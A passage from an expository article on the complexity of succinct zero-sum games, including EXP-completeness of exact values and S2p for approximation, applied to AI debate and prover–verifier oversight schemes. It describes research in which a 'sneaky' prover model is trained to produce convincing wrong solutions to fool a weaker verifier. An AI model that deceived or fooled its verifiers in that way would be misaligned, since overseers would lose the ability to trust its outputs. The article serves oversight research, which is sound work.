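# The complexity of equilibria in succinctly represented games, and what it means for debate and prover–verifier games

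## Games too large to write down, and what it means to solve one

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what other people choose. Its simplest case is the two-player zero-sum game, such as chess for a stake, where whatever one side wins the other loses. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a problem requires as its input grows. The time and memory needed to solve a game depend a good deal on how the game is described. A computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game quickly if it is given the complete table of payoffs. It may need exponential time if it is given only a short rule for computing them, because the full table can have more entries than anyone could list. Games of this kind entered AI safety in 2018, when researchers at OpenAI proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other before a judge, in a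 game whose moves are texts.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

In the table below, the row player picks a row and the column player picks a column at the same time. The row player then pays the column player the number where the two cross.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 |

A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, here one row or one column. If the row player has to announce a pure strategy first, the column player can take 3 after "row 1" but only 2 after "row 2", so the row player can guarantee paying no more than 2. If the column player has to announce first, column 1 may bring in nothing, but column 2 brings in at least 1. Which player gets the difference between 1 and 2 depends on who better predicts the other's choice.

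A mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies, closes that gap. Suppose the row player chooses row 1 with probability p. The column player then wins 3p on average with column 1 and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p with column 2. These are equal at p = 1/2, where both are 1.5, so a coin toss holds the row player's average loss to 1.5 against either column and therefore against any mixture of columns. The column player can do the same calculation. Choosing column 1 with probability q wins 1 + 2q on average against row 1 and 2 − 2q against row 2. These are equal at q = 1/4, where both are again 1.5.

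The two guarantees always meet like this. John von Neumann proved it in 1928, and the result goes by the name of the minimax theorem. Write M(P, Q) for the expected payment when the row player uses the mixed strategy P and the column player uses Q. Then

min over P of (max over Q of M(P, Q)) = max over Q of (min over P of M(P, Q)) = v.

The number v is the value of the game. A player who has to reveal a mixed strategy first loses nothing by doing so, provided the opponent learns only the probabilities and not the action drawn. A strategy that guarantees v is optimal, and one that guarantees v to within ε is ε-optimal. If the row player above uses p = 0.52 instead of 0.5, the payoff in column 1 is 1.56, so the strategy is 0.06-optimal. Complexity theorists usually scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so that an ε of 0.01 means the same thing in every game.

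### Linear programming, and where it stops helping

For a table of any size, the row player's problem is a linear program, which is a search for numbers that make a linear expression as small as possible while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. For the table above, the row player must find p₁ and p₂, neither negative and summing to 1, that make v as small as possible while 3p₁ ≤ v and p₁ + 2p₂ ≤ v. A bigger game has one probability for each row and one such inequality for each column. Algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues note in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* that finding optimal strategies for a table is equivalent to solving linear programs.

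The running time is polynomial in the length of the input, which here is the whole table. If each move is a string of n bits, the table has 2^n rows and 2^n columns, or about 1.6 × 10^60 entries for n = 100. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the table is therefore exponential in n, and the linear program itself is too long to write.

*Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) proves that an algorithm that can only look up payoffs needs k² lookups in the worst case, one for every entry in the table, to find an exact equilibrium of a k-by-k game, even when the game is zero-sum. The bound doesn't cover algorithms that are also given the rule that generates the entries, and studying that rule might reveal a shortcut.

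### A game as a circuit

A succinct game comes with such a rule. Fortnow and colleagues define the game by a Boolean circuit C, a fixed wiring of AND, OR and NOT gates, which takes the row number i and the column number j and outputs the payoff M(i, j). *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) uses the same definition for any number of players, with one circuit for each player's payoff. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) lists "circuit games", "succinct games" and "polynomially definable games" as names that different authors use for much the same object. The definition is broad because circuits capture essentially any format in which the payoffs are efficient to compute, as Schoenebeck and Vadhan observe in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (2012). They also point out that having many players can make a game's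 table too large, since a game with n players and two strategies each needs a table of n · 2^n numbers. The relevant case for debate is two players with very many strategies.

A hiding game makes a good first specimen. The row player hides an n-bit number x, the column player guesses an n-bit number y, and the column player wins 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The payoff formula is

C(x, y) = (x₁ = y₁) AND (x₂ = y₂) AND … AND (xₙ = yₙ).

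For n = 100, this takes 100 comparisons and 99 ANDs, while the table has about 10^60 entries. The game is still easy to solve because it has a symmetry that most games described by circuits lack. If the row player hides the number uniformly at random, every guess succeeds with probability 2^−n. If the column player guesses uniformly at random, the guess is correct with the same probability wherever the number is hidden. The value of the game is therefore 2^−n.

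### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources they need. P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, where the assignment is the proof. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, and EXP contains those that it can decide in exponential time. Each class contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that P and EXP differ. They expect all four classes to differ, but no one has proved it for any two neighbouring classes.

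A reduction is a fast translation of instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the answers. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. For any formula φ, let C(x, y) = φ(y), so that the column player wins by naming a satisfying assignment and the row player's move has no effect. The value of this game is 1 if φ is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. Since satisfiability is NP-complete, telling succinct games of value 1 from those of value 0 is NP-hard. This hardness comes from one player's search through a huge space, and the general problem, in which both players' moves can matter, is at least as hard.

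An oracle is an imagined subroutine that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. Theorists use an NP oracle, for example, to study what else would become easy if NP were easy. A promise problem is a yes-or-no problem in which any answer is accepted for some inputs. If the problem is "is the value at least 0.6, or at most 0.4?", an algorithm may give either answer when the value is 0.5. Questions about approximation naturally take this form, because an approximation cannot settle borderline cases.

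### Four tasks that go by the name of solving

Solving a game can mean any of four tasks. In the hiding game with n = 100, these tasks require very different outputs.

| Task | What the algorithm must return | In the hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the exact value | Whether the value is at least a given threshold t | "Yes" exactly when t is at most 2^−100 |
| Approximating the value | A number within ε of the value | 0 is good enough for any practical ε |
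| Finding a good strategy | A description of an ε-optimal mixed strategy | "All numbers equally likely" |
| Choosing the next move | One move, drawn from a good strategy | The result of 100 coin tosses |

Deciding the exact value of a succinct zero-sum game is EXP-complete, but approximating it to within a fixed ε is complete for promise-S2p, a much lower class. In that class, the side that is right has one short message that beats every message from the other side. The exponential time needed to find exact equilibria of succinct games therefore need not carry over to the approximate play of trained systems.

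A game's value can also be easy to compute even when no fast way to find an optimal strategy is known. Suppose the column player wins by naming a divisor of a fixed large number N other than 1 and N. The value is 1 if N is composite and 0 if it is prime, so a fast primality test computes it exactly. But finding a winning strategy means finding such a divisor, and no polynomial-time algorithm for doing this on ordinary computers is known.

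An algorithm that chooses moves well for both sides can also be used to approximate the value of the game. This holds even though choosing a move looks like the most modest task, since the player never has to describe the distribution behind it. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm draws moves from ε-optimal strategies for both sides. If it plays against itself a few thousand times, the average payoff estimates an expected payoff that is within ε of the value, with a sampling error of only about 0.02. So if approximating the value is hard for some family of games, playing both sides of those games well is hard too. The argument doesn't show that playing one side well is hard, which matters for oversight, where the hope is that the honest side has the easier job. A trained neural network performs only the task of choosing a move. It outputs a move, or the next piece of a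 text, and nobody reads a value or a strategy off it.

### Equilibria, leaders and dominant strategies

Games that are not zero-sum generally have no single value, so game theorists describe the outcome of play through equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player gains more than ε that way. In two-player zero-sum games, the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies. In the worked example, these strategies put probability one half on row 1 and one quarter on column 1. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for each player to toss fairly, and Schoenebeck and Vadhan calculate that in any ε-Nash equilibrium each probability is within 2ε of one half.

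In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The follower sees it and plays a best response, and the leader chooses with that response in mind. If players of a zero-sum game can commit to mixed strategies, the order doesn't matter, by the minimax theorem. The order can matter when they must commit to pure strategies, as in the worked example, where the row player loses 2 by leading but only 1 when the column player leads.

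A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. The worked example has none, because row 2 is better against column 1 and worse against column 2. If the 2 in the corner were a 0, row 2 would be dominant. A player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict the opponent, so this guarantee is the easiest of the three to rely on, but it is also the rarest. In recent work on debate, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) states its guarantees for a Stackelberg equilibrium with a fixed leader, because its construction of the second debater works only once the first has committed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which honest and correct play is a dominant-strategy equilibrium for both debaters.

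### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem that, in training, people can reward an AI system for good answers only if they can tell which answers are good. It proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents consider decisive, not all the reasons for and against each destination. Similarly, a novice at Go can count the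 final score of a game without understanding the moves.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their theoretical analogy, a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge, and optimal debate decides every problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) restates that result and makes explicit its main condition, that the debaters have unbounded computing power.

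In the simplest version of debate, Alice and Bob each submit one n-bit text at the same time, and a program judges them. The payoff table has a row for each text Alice could submit and a column for each text Bob could submit, and the program computes any cell on request. This is a succinct game in the strict sense. If Bob instead reads Alice's text before he answers, each of his pure strategies is a complete plan that assigns a reply to each of the 2^n texts Alice might submit, and there are (2^n)^(2^n) such plans. Even for ten-bit texts, the number of columns has more than 3,000 digits. The judge's rule is as short as before, but the name of a single column is now exponentially long, so no small circuit can take it as input. Theorems about circuit games therefore do not automatically apply to a debate with replies.

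The set of strategies can be restricted in at least three ways. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets the strategies be computer programs. The question x and the judge V define a game G(V, x), one for each question, in which the first player's payoff is the probability that V accepts and the second player's is the probability that it does not. The 2025 paper on prover–estimator debate uses finite sets of functions and a single game across many questions. In that game, x is drawn at random, one player claims a yes or a no, and the judge turns the ensuing exchange into a number between −1 and 1. Which claims are true depends on a language, meaning the set of all inputs whose correct answer is "yes". The aim is for the first player to answer almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. A third option, close to practice, is to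 let the debaters be networks of fixed size. A strategy is then a long but finite list of weights, and running the two networks and a judge program computes the corresponding cell of the payoff table.

Both of these papers model human judgement as an oracle that answers single questions, so the judge is like the sealed boxes described earlier. A researcher can study the wiring of a circuit, but can learn what a human judge would decide only by predicting it or by asking, and each question takes somebody's time.

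### Prover–verifier games

A prover–verifier game makes the judge a player with its own reward, whereas the judge in a debate is part of the rules. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train two networks together on yes-or-no problems. The verifier is weak but trusted, and is rewarded for answering correctly. The prover is stronger but untrusted. It sends the verifier a message and is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. Their rewards align when the true answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no", so the game as a whole is not zero-sum and has no value in von Neumann's sense. The aim is a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

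Whether equilibrium play has these properties depends on the order in which the players commit. Anil and colleagues show that if the prover commits first, it does best to send messages that carry no information about the answer. If the verifier commits first and sees the problem only afterwards, the Stackelberg equilibria correspond to complete and sound verification. If they play simultaneously, complete and sound protocols are Nash equilibria, but so is the outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover.

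*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applies the game to language models and grade-school mathematics. The prover is randomly assigned one of two roles. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier, a smaller model, reads a problem and a proposed solution and returns a score between 0 and 1. In training, it is penalised for wrong scores on an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions. Written out in full, the game would be a table with a row for every possible verifier and a column for every possible prover, and each cell would hold the two players' payoffs, averaged over the problems. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as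 leader exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. They have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, so they train the two models in alternation and look for an approximate local equilibrium.

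## Why the exact value takes exponential time

Writing out the whole table of a succinct zero-sum game and solving it by linear programming gives the exact value but takes exponential time. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) proved that deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better on every game. The table method puts the problem in EXP, so only its hardness needs a proof.

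Fortnow and colleagues give a short proof of the hardness half. They first show that the value of a game given by an ordinary payoff table can encode the output of a logic circuit. They then let that circuit grow to exponential size while its description stays small. The proof therefore involves both a large circuit, which the game encodes, and a small circuit, which computes the entries of the payoff table.

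### A payoff table that checks a computation

The monotone circuit value problem is to decide whether a circuit built only from AND and OR gates outputs 1 on fixed inputs. It is P-complete, so every polynomial-time computation translates into it. The lack of NOT gates matters little, because a designer can run a second wire alongside each wire to carry the opposite signal, and negate by swapping the two.

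The payoff table has two columns for every wire w. Column w stands for the claim that the wire carries 1, and column w′ for the claim that it carries 0. The column player makes only one claim per round, but a mixed strategy can give probability to claims about every wire. If there are m wires, an honest column player makes the true claim about each wire with probability 1/m.

The row player checks this description by choosing a row. In the table below, q(w) is the probability that the column player plays column w, and all payoffs not listed are 0.

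| Row | Payoffs to the column player | Condition for not losing |
|---|---|---|
| One for each ordered pair of wires u, v | −1 at u and u′, +1 at v and v′ | q(u) + q(u′) ≤ q(v) + q(v′) |
| One for the output wire o | −1 at o′ | q(o′) = 0 |
| One for each input wire i that carries 1 | −1 at i′ | q(i′) = 0 |
| One for each input wire i that carries 0 | −1 at i | q(i) = 0 |
| One for each gate w = u OR v | −1 at w, +1 at u and at v | q(w) ≤ q(u) + q(v) |
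| Two for each gate w = u AND v | −1 at w, +1 at u in one row and at v in the other | q(w) ≤ q(u) and q(w) ≤ q(v) |

Suppose the circuit outputs 1. Then the honest description meets every condition, and the column player can guarantee at least 0. The value is exactly 0, because the row player can choose the row for (u, v) or the row for (v, u) with equal probability, and their payoffs cancel.

Now suppose the circuit outputs 0 and some mixture still meets every condition. The pair rows force the mixture to give each wire a total of exactly 1/m. Input wires that carry 0 have q(i) = 0, and by induction every gate that outputs 0 has q(w) = 0. So q(o) = 0 and the output wire's entire 1/m is on o′, which violates the output row's condition. Every mixture therefore loses against some row, so the value is negative.

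The gate rows detect only unsupported claims that a gate outputs 1. The column player can falsely claim that a gate outputs 0 without violating any gate row, but this doesn't help, because in a circuit without NOT gates, changing a gate's value from 1 to 0 can never change the circuit's output from 0 to 1.

### The reduction on three wires

Let wire a carry 1, let wire b carry 0, and let the output be c = a OR b. The column player's honest description puts probability 1/3 on each of a, b′ and c. The input and output rows penalise only a′, b and c′, which have probability 0. In the OR row, the 1/3 for a cancels the 1/3 for c, and the pair rows also total 0. The value is 0, which encodes a true output.

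Replace the gate with c = a AND b, and the output becomes 0. An honest column player now has to put 1/3 on c′ and loses 1/3 to the output row. It is better to spread the falsehood over several wires, with 4/11 on a, 1/11 on b, 3/11 on b′, 2/11 on c and 1/11 on c′. No row then wins more than 1/11 from the column player. No mixture of columns can improve on that, because the row player has a mixture of five rows that wins exactly 1/11 against every column:

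| Row | Probability | a | a′ | b | b′ | c | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair row (a, c) | 1/11 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair row (b, c) | 1/11 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND row for b | 3/11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Input b carries 0 | 3/11 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output row | 3/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average payoff | | −1/11 | −1/11 | −1/11 | −1/11 | −1/11 | −1/11 |

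In column c, for instance, the average is (1 + 1 − 3)/11. So the value of the AND game is −1/11, and knowing whether the value is at least 0 is enough to determine the gate's output.

### Exponentially long computations with short descriptions

The history of a program that runs for T steps fits on a grid with one row per step and one column per memory cell. In a Turing machine, the standard model of computation, the read–write head moves at most one cell per step, so the content of a square depends only on three squares in the previous row, those for the same cell and its two neighbours. A small block of gates computes a square from those three, and about T² copies of that block make up a circuit for the whole run.

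If T is 2^n, this circuit is too large to write down. But its layout is so regular that a wire can be identified by a step number, a cell number and a position within the block, which together take about 2n bits plus a constant. One wire can feed another only if their step numbers differ by one and their cell numbers by at most one, and the fixed wiring of the block then determines whether it does. The program's input appears only in the first line of the grid.

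A small circuit can compute these payoffs, which are always −1, 0 or 1. It takes the name of a row, which gives the kind of check and the wires involved, and the name of a column, which gives a wire and a claimed value. The value of the resulting game is at least 0 exactly when the program accepts its input within 2^n steps. Longer running times such as 2^(n²) lengthen the names by only a polynomial factor, so the construction covers all of EXP.

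The payoff circuit needs only two possible outputs, not three. *Patience of Matrix Games* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2012) shows how to convert any game with payoffs −1, 0 and 1 into one that a player either wins or loses, by doubling every row and column and replacing each payoff of 0 with a round of matching pennies. The threshold of 0 then becomes a winning probability of 1/2.

### Why no unproven assumption is needed

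Most hardness results in complexity theory are conditional. The satisfiability game of the previous section, for example, is intractable only if P and NP differ. EXP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, algorithms can always solve more problems when given sufficiently more time.

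Some problems are in EXP but not in P. One is to decide whether a given program, run on its own text of length n, answers "no" within 2^n steps. Simulating the program decides this in exponential time. Suppose a polynomial-time program Q could also decide it for every program. We could then add comments to Q until its text was long enough for Q to finish within 2^n steps on it. Run on that text, Q would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no", which is impossible.

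This question reduces to computing the exact value of a succinct game, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute that value for all succinct games. This would be true even if P equaled NP or PSPACE. A finer version of the theorem gives an exponential lower bound. For some constant c > 0, every algorithm for the exact value takes more than 2^(s^c) steps on some payoff circuits of length s, for infinitely many s.

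These results concern the worst case. The hiding game, for example, is easy to solve despite its large table. The theorem also doesn't establish how large a circuit must be before the difficulty appears.

### Logical formulas are no easier than circuits

Finding the exact value still takes exponential time in some games with a simpler kind of rule. *DVALUE for Boolean games is EXP-complete* (Ianovski, 2018) proves this for two-player zero-sum Boolean games. In these games, each player controls some of the variables of a logical formula, and both players set their variables to true or false at the same time. Player One wins if the formula is true, and Player Two wins otherwise.

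A formula is a circuit in which each gate's result can feed only one other gate, so a formula has to repeat the computation of an intermediate result each time it uses it. Nobody knows whether every circuit has an equivalent formula of comparable length, and Ianovski (2016), in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, points out that a way to translate every circuit into such a formula would collapse a hierarchy of classes in the theory of parallel computing. So hardness results for circuit games don't automatically apply to Boolean games.

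Ianovski proves this directly by translating the original construction of Feigenbaum and colleagues. In the game, Player One names a fact about a run of the machine, such as "cell 5 holds a 1 at step 12". Player Two names a rule, such as "if these three neighbouring cells hold these symbols, the middle cell holds a 1 at the next step". Player One gains 1 if the fact is the rule's conclusion, loses 1 if it is one of the rule's premises, and gets 0 otherwise. The game adds (j − 1)/R to each payoff, where j is the number of premises in the rule and R is the number of true facts in the whole run.

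If the machine accepts, Player One can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 0 by choosing uniformly among the R true facts. For instance, against a rule with three true premises and a true conclusion, the expected payoff is (1 − 3 + 2)/R = 0. If the machine does not accept, this strategy has an expected payoff of −1/R against the rule that requires acceptance, and no other mixed strategy guarantees at least 0 against every rule.

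Expressing this game as a Boolean formula raises two problems. First, the formula has to test whether the fact matches the rule, so Ianovski writes comparisons of binary numbers as short formulas. For example, two numbers are equal if p₁ ↔ q₁, p₂ ↔ q₂ and so on down to the last digit. Second, a Boolean game can only be won or lost, but the construction needs fractional payoffs.

Ianovski handles the fractions with small games inside the large one. In a small game with payoff *a*/*b*, *b* numbers are arranged in a circle. Player One picks a run of *a* consecutive numbers, Player Two picks a single number, and Player One wins if the run contains it. Both do best to choose uniformly at random, so Player One wins with probability *a*/*b*. The numbers are written in binary, so the formula for this game stays short even when *b* is huge. Ianovski rescales the original payoffs to lie between 0 and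 1 and uses fifteen such games, one for each combination of outcome and number of premises. The value of the whole game is at least 1/2 exactly when the machine accepts.

Deciding the exact value of a Boolean game is therefore also EXP-complete. The same result holds for any format that can express such formulas without making them much longer, whether it describes payoffs with logic, program code or a list of rules.

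### Differences too small to measure

All the payoffs in Fortnow and colleagues' game are −1, 0 or 1, but the game's value, which decides the answer, can be extremely close to 0. If the circuit outputs 0, a column player who describes it honestly loses only to the output row, and loses only 1/m, so the value lies between −1/m and 0. For a run of 2^100 steps, the circuit has at least 4^100 wires, so whether the program accepts depends on a difference of less than 10^−60.

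The difference can be much smaller than 1/m, because OR gates let the probability on a false claim grow from layer to layer. For example, a circuit might have 21 layers of two wires each, where both bottom wires carry 0 and every other wire is the OR of the two wires in the layer below. The column player can put probability δ on a false 1 for each bottom wire, 3δ for each wire in the next layer, 7δ in the one after that, and so on, without losing more than δ to any row. In the top layer, almost all of each wire's 1/42 share of the probability is on the false 1. This works with δ = 1/(42 × 2^21), or about one in 88 million, in a game with only 84 columns.

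The same thing happens in a game that two people could play. Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015), in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, study guessing games in which one player hides a number between 1 and m. A correct guess helps the guesser, a guess that is too high loses, and one that is too low postpones the outcome. In a one-round version, let a correct guess pay 1, a low guess 1/2 and a high guess 0. The guesser does best to make each number half as likely as the one before it, and the value is

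1/2 + 1/(2^(m+1) − 2).

With two numbers, this is 2/3. With ten numbers, it exceeds 1/2 by about 0.0005, and with twenty, by less than one in two million. If the numbers are ten-bit strings, so that m = 1,024, the payoff rule is still a simple comparison, but the excess over 1/2 has 308 zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit.

There is a limit to how close a value can come to a threshold without reaching it. A theorem of Shapley and Snow shows that the value of a game is a ratio of two numbers computed from determinants of part of its table. For the two-by-two game at the start of the previous section, the ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. Hansen and colleagues use the theorem to bound the denominator for an n-by-n win-lose game by (n + 2)^((n+2)/2)/2^(n+1). For a table of 100 rows, this bound is about 10^72, and a computer can easily handle numbers of that size. For a table of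 2^k rows, the denominator can have more than 2^k digits once k is large.

Exact play can also require probabilities that are too long to write out. Hansen and colleagues construct a win-lose game with n = 2^k rows, whose entries can be computed in time polynomial in k. Optimal play in this game needs a positive probability of roughly 2^n/n^(n/2). A player willing to give up ε of the payoff needs no probability much below ε²/ln n.

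*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) distinguishes two ways a game can encode a yes-or-no question. In the exact model, the answer is "yes" if the game's value is at least 1/2 and "no" otherwise. In the approximate model, the value is at least 2/3 for "yes" and at most 1/3 for "no". The EXP-completeness of succinct games is a theorem about the exact model.

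The exact model requires too much precision when payoffs have to be measured. If the only evidence is the outcome of repeated play, distinguishing a winning probability of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + δ takes on the order of 1/δ² rounds. For the guessing game with twenty numbers, that is about four trillion rounds, even if both players already know their optimal strategies. More rounds don't help if the scoring itself is inaccurate. If each measured payoff may be wrong by up to η, the value can shift by up to η. When the measured value is within η of the threshold, the true value could then be on either side of it, and even unlimited computing power can't determine which from the measurements.

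Noise leaves the exact problem as hard as before if its effect is known exactly. For example, if a judge reverses exactly one verdict in ten at random, a value of v becomes 0.1 + 0.8v, and the threshold changes by the same formula. But nobody knows the error rate of a human judge or a trained model to sixty decimal places. When payoffs come from such a source, a hardness result matters in practice only if it holds for values that are clearly separated, such as 0.4 and 0.6.

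## How hard it is to approximate the value

Distinguishing a value of at least 0.6 from one of at most 0.4 is NP-hard, but still much easier than computing the value exactly. Much of the difference comes from the size of the strategies. An optimal strategy can require a separate probability for each of exponentially many moves, while a player who accepts a small loss can always choose at random from a fairly short list of moves.

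### Short lists of moves

In a game with n rows, m columns and payoffs between 0 and 1, each player has an ε-optimal strategy that picks uniformly at random from a list of k pure strategies, possibly with repeats, whenever k > ln(max(n, m))/(2ε²). Newman, Althöfer, and Lipton and Young all found versions of this theorem in the early 1990s. Lipton and Young's proof, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, takes only a few lines.

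The proof builds the list by drawing k rows independently from an optimal mixed strategy of the row player. Against any fixed column, the loss from each drawn row is a random number between 0 and 1 with expectation at most v. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its expectation, the average loss of the k rows is v + ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²). For k above ln m/(2ε²), this probability is less than 1/m. There are m columns, so the expected number of columns against which the list's average loss is v + ε or more is less than 1. Some list must therefore have no such column, and picking a row uniformly at random from that list is an ε-optimal strategy.

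The length of a player's list depends on how many moves the opponent has. Against an opponent with two columns, 35 rows are enough for ε = 0.1, even if the player has a billion to choose from.

In a debate where each side submits one message of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000^1,000 possible messages. That is about 10^4,699, but its natural logarithm is only about 10,820. At ε = 0.1, a debater can therefore play well with a list of about 541,000 messages. Doubling the length of the messages would double the length of the list. Reducing ε to 0.01 instead would multiply it by 100, to about 54 million.

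These numbers are upper limits. For the game of hiding a 100-bit number, the theorem gives a list of 3,466 numbers at ε = 0.1, but ten are enough, because a guess then succeeds at most one time in ten. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the list, because its proof samples from an optimal strategy, and nobody has one.

Lipton and Young apply the theorem to a game in which one player picks a circuit of size s and the other picks an n-bit input, hoping the circuit will answer it wrongly. If some yes-or-no problem needs circuits at least 27n times larger than s, then for large enough n there is a fixed list of 9s inputs on which every circuit of size s gets at least one in six wrong. If a random mixture of small circuits did well on every input, a majority vote among a short list of them would be a correct circuit of moderate size, which contradicts the assumption. The list of inputs is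 therefore a short test that every circuit of size s fails, though it may be hard to find.

### One message that beats every reply

The complexity class that matches the approximate problem is S2p, which Canetti and, independently, Russell and Sundaram introduced in the 1990s, before this result. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) describes it using an efficient verifier and two all-powerful provers, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". Each prover sends one message, and the prover who is right always has a message that wins no matter what the other sends.

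In a payoff table where 1 is a win for the yes side, some column contains only 1s when the correct answer is yes, and some row contains only 0s when it is no. No table can have both, because the entry where they cross would have to be both 1 and 0. The promise version of the class requires an unbeatable message only for inputs the promise covers.

Fortnow and colleagues prove that approximating the value is complete for promise-S2p. The input is a payoff circuit, a threshold u and a gap γ. The promise is that the value is either at least u + γ or at most u − γ, and the task is to decide which.

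To prove hardness, we use the verifier of any problem in promise-S2p as the payoff circuit. A yes instance gives a table with a column of 1s, which has value 1, and a no instance gives a table with a row of 0s, which has value 0. An algorithm that can tell values of at least 5/6 from values of at most 1/6 therefore decides the problem.

Membership in the class is less obvious for the approximate problem, since in most games neither player has a single unbeatable move. In matching pennies, for example, heads and tails each lose to one of the opponent's choices. Fortnow and colleagues get around this by letting each side submit a list of moves. The verifier averages the payoffs over every pair of moves from the two lists, and the column player wins if the average is above u.

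Suppose the value is at least u + γ. By the theorem on short lists, the column player has a γ/2-optimal list, which earns more than u on average against every row. The list therefore also earns more than u on average against every list of rows, so it is unbeatable in the new game. If the value is at most u − γ, the row player has an unbeatable list for the same reason.

To tell 0.6 from 0.4 in the token game, the verifier needs about 2.2 million messages in each list and has to compute about 4.7 trillion payoffs. The work is polynomial because the lists grow only in proportion to the length of a message, but they also grow with 1/γ². With a gap of 10^−60, like those in the exact problem, each list would have more than 10^120 entries, so the theorem does not make exact values easier to compute.

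S2p contains NP because, in the satisfiability game described earlier, any satisfying assignment is an unbeatable message for the yes side, and if none exists, every message from the no side is unbeatable.

S2p also lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes between NP and PSPACE. That level consists of Σ2p, whose questions have the form "is there a y that works for every z?", and Π2p, whose questions have the form "is there, for every z, a y that works?". The answer to an S2p problem is "yes" exactly when some column beats every row, and also exactly when every row loses to some column, so every problem in S2p belongs to both classes.

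*Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* narrows the range further. S2p contains P^NP, the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide with an NP oracle, and MA, in which a single prover sends a proof and the verifier checks it using randomness. Cai proved an upper bound, that S2p lies in ZPP^NP. A ZPP^NP algorithm runs in polynomial time with random numbers and an NP oracle, and it never gives a wrong answer but occasionally reports failure.

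Fortnow and colleagues give a proof that MA lies in S2p in which the players supply the verifier's coin tosses. The column player submits a proof y and a string of bits z, the row player submits a string w, and the verifier checks y using the bitwise sum of z and w in place of random bits. If either player chooses a string uniformly at random, the sum is uniformly random whatever the other player does. When there is a good proof, the column player can submit it with a random z and win with probability above 2/3. When there is none, the row player can choose w at random and keep the column player's probability of winning below 1/3, whatever proof is submitted. Approximating the value is therefore enough to decide whether a good proof exists. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle* (2025) extends the containment and settles an open question by showing that S2p contains every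 problem a polynomial-time algorithm can decide with an oracle for MA-type promise problems.

### Learning to play by repetition

Fortnow and colleagues also describe an algorithm that finds good lists for both players. It adapts multiplicative weights, a method that Freund and Schapire analysed for playing the same game many times. The row player starts with the uniform mixture over all rows. In each round, the column player plays a best reply to the current mixture. The row player then multiplies the probability of each row by β^(loss), where β is a number below 1 and the loss is what that row would have incurred in this round. This makes rows with larger losses less likely relative to the others, and the row player rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

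The guessing game from the previous section illustrates the method. A correct guess scores 1, a low guess 1/2 and a high guess 0. If the hidden number can only be 1 or 2, the game's value is 2/3. With β = 1/2, an unusually large step that keeps the arithmetic simple, play goes as follows.

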